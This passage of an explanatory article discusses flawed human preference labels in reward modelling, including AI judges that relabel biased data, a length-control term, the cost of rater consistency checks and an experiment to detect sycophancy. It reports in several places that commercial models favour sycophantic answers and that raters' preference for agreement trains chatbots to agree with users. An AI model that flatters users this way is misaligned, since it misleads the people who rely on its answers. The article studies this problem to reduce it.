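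The improvement depended on how well the judge recognised each kind of bias. Compared with ordinary training, accuracy rose by over 80 percentage points for the 21 kinds that the judge recognised more than 85% of the time, but by at most one point for the four kinds where it did little better than guessing. So the correct answers came largely from the judge's knowledge, and a developer with such a good judge might use it to label the data directly.

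Horter and colleagues did not test sycophancy, and AI judges may be less suitable for it. The commercial models that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested preferred sycophantic answers far more often than people did. A judge with that preference would give more weight to the labels that cause sycophancy. Horter and colleagues also acknowledge a risk of paternalism when an AI model overrules what people say they prefer. Overruling a rater is easier to defend when she has made an error in probability than when she has chosen the kinder reply to someone in distress.

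A developer who suspects one particular trait can control for it by adding a term to the model:

log-odds = difference in rewards + w × difference in length

The extra term captures the raters' preference for longer answers, and the developer leaves it out when training the chatbot. In Xing's terms, this treats the whole effect of length as a default, which may be wrong because length can be part of quality. A similar term for agreement would be about 0.24 in Anthropic's data, where agreement raised an answer's chance of winning from 50% to 56%. Leaving it out would also remove the credit for agreeing with users who are right, as would a penalty on agreement.

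### What the checks cost

Trap questions add only a few seconds to a session, and the software can record response times anyway, so both checks cost less than repeats. Ghafouri and colleagues estimate the extra expense of three levels of checking.

| Level | Extra cost | Main additions |
|---|---|---|
| Light | 5–10% | Repeats of 5 to 8% of each rater's items |
| Targeted | 15–25% | Repeats, plus the same items in different words |
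| Research | 50% or more | A second round after one or two weeks, comparisons between groups, and interviews |

In their example of the light version, five raters each judge 2,000 items at $0.50 per judgement. Repeating 5% of the items adds 500 judgements and $250 to the $5,000 cost. They recommend at least 15 to 20 repeats per rater, but that is too few for a strict cut-off. A rater who repeats her choice 68% of the time in the long run could easily score from 50% to 85% on 20 repeats. With the example's 100 repeats per rater, the range narrows to about 59% to 77%.

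Discarding labels can cost more than checking them. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* began with 972 judgements, not counting repeats. Quality filters removed 151, and the researchers then dropped ties and slight preferences. That left 291 for their reward model, less than a third of the labels they had paid for.

Paying raters to work more slowly might save money. In Xing's model, when attention is low, halving it roughly quadruples the number of labels a developer needs to learn which answer is better. If doubling the time per label doubled attention, each label would cost twice as much but the developer would need only a quarter as many, so the total cost would halve. Nobody has shown that attention rises in proportion to time, and Xing proposes experiments on this. More attention wouldn't change Ben's preference for kindness.

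For sycophancy, the $250 might be better spent on showing raters the same two answers in three versions, with the user's opinion unchanged, reversed and removed. About 170 labels for each version would cost $255 at the same rate. The repeats would show how often raters change their minds, while the three versions would show whether the user's opinion affects which answer they prefer.
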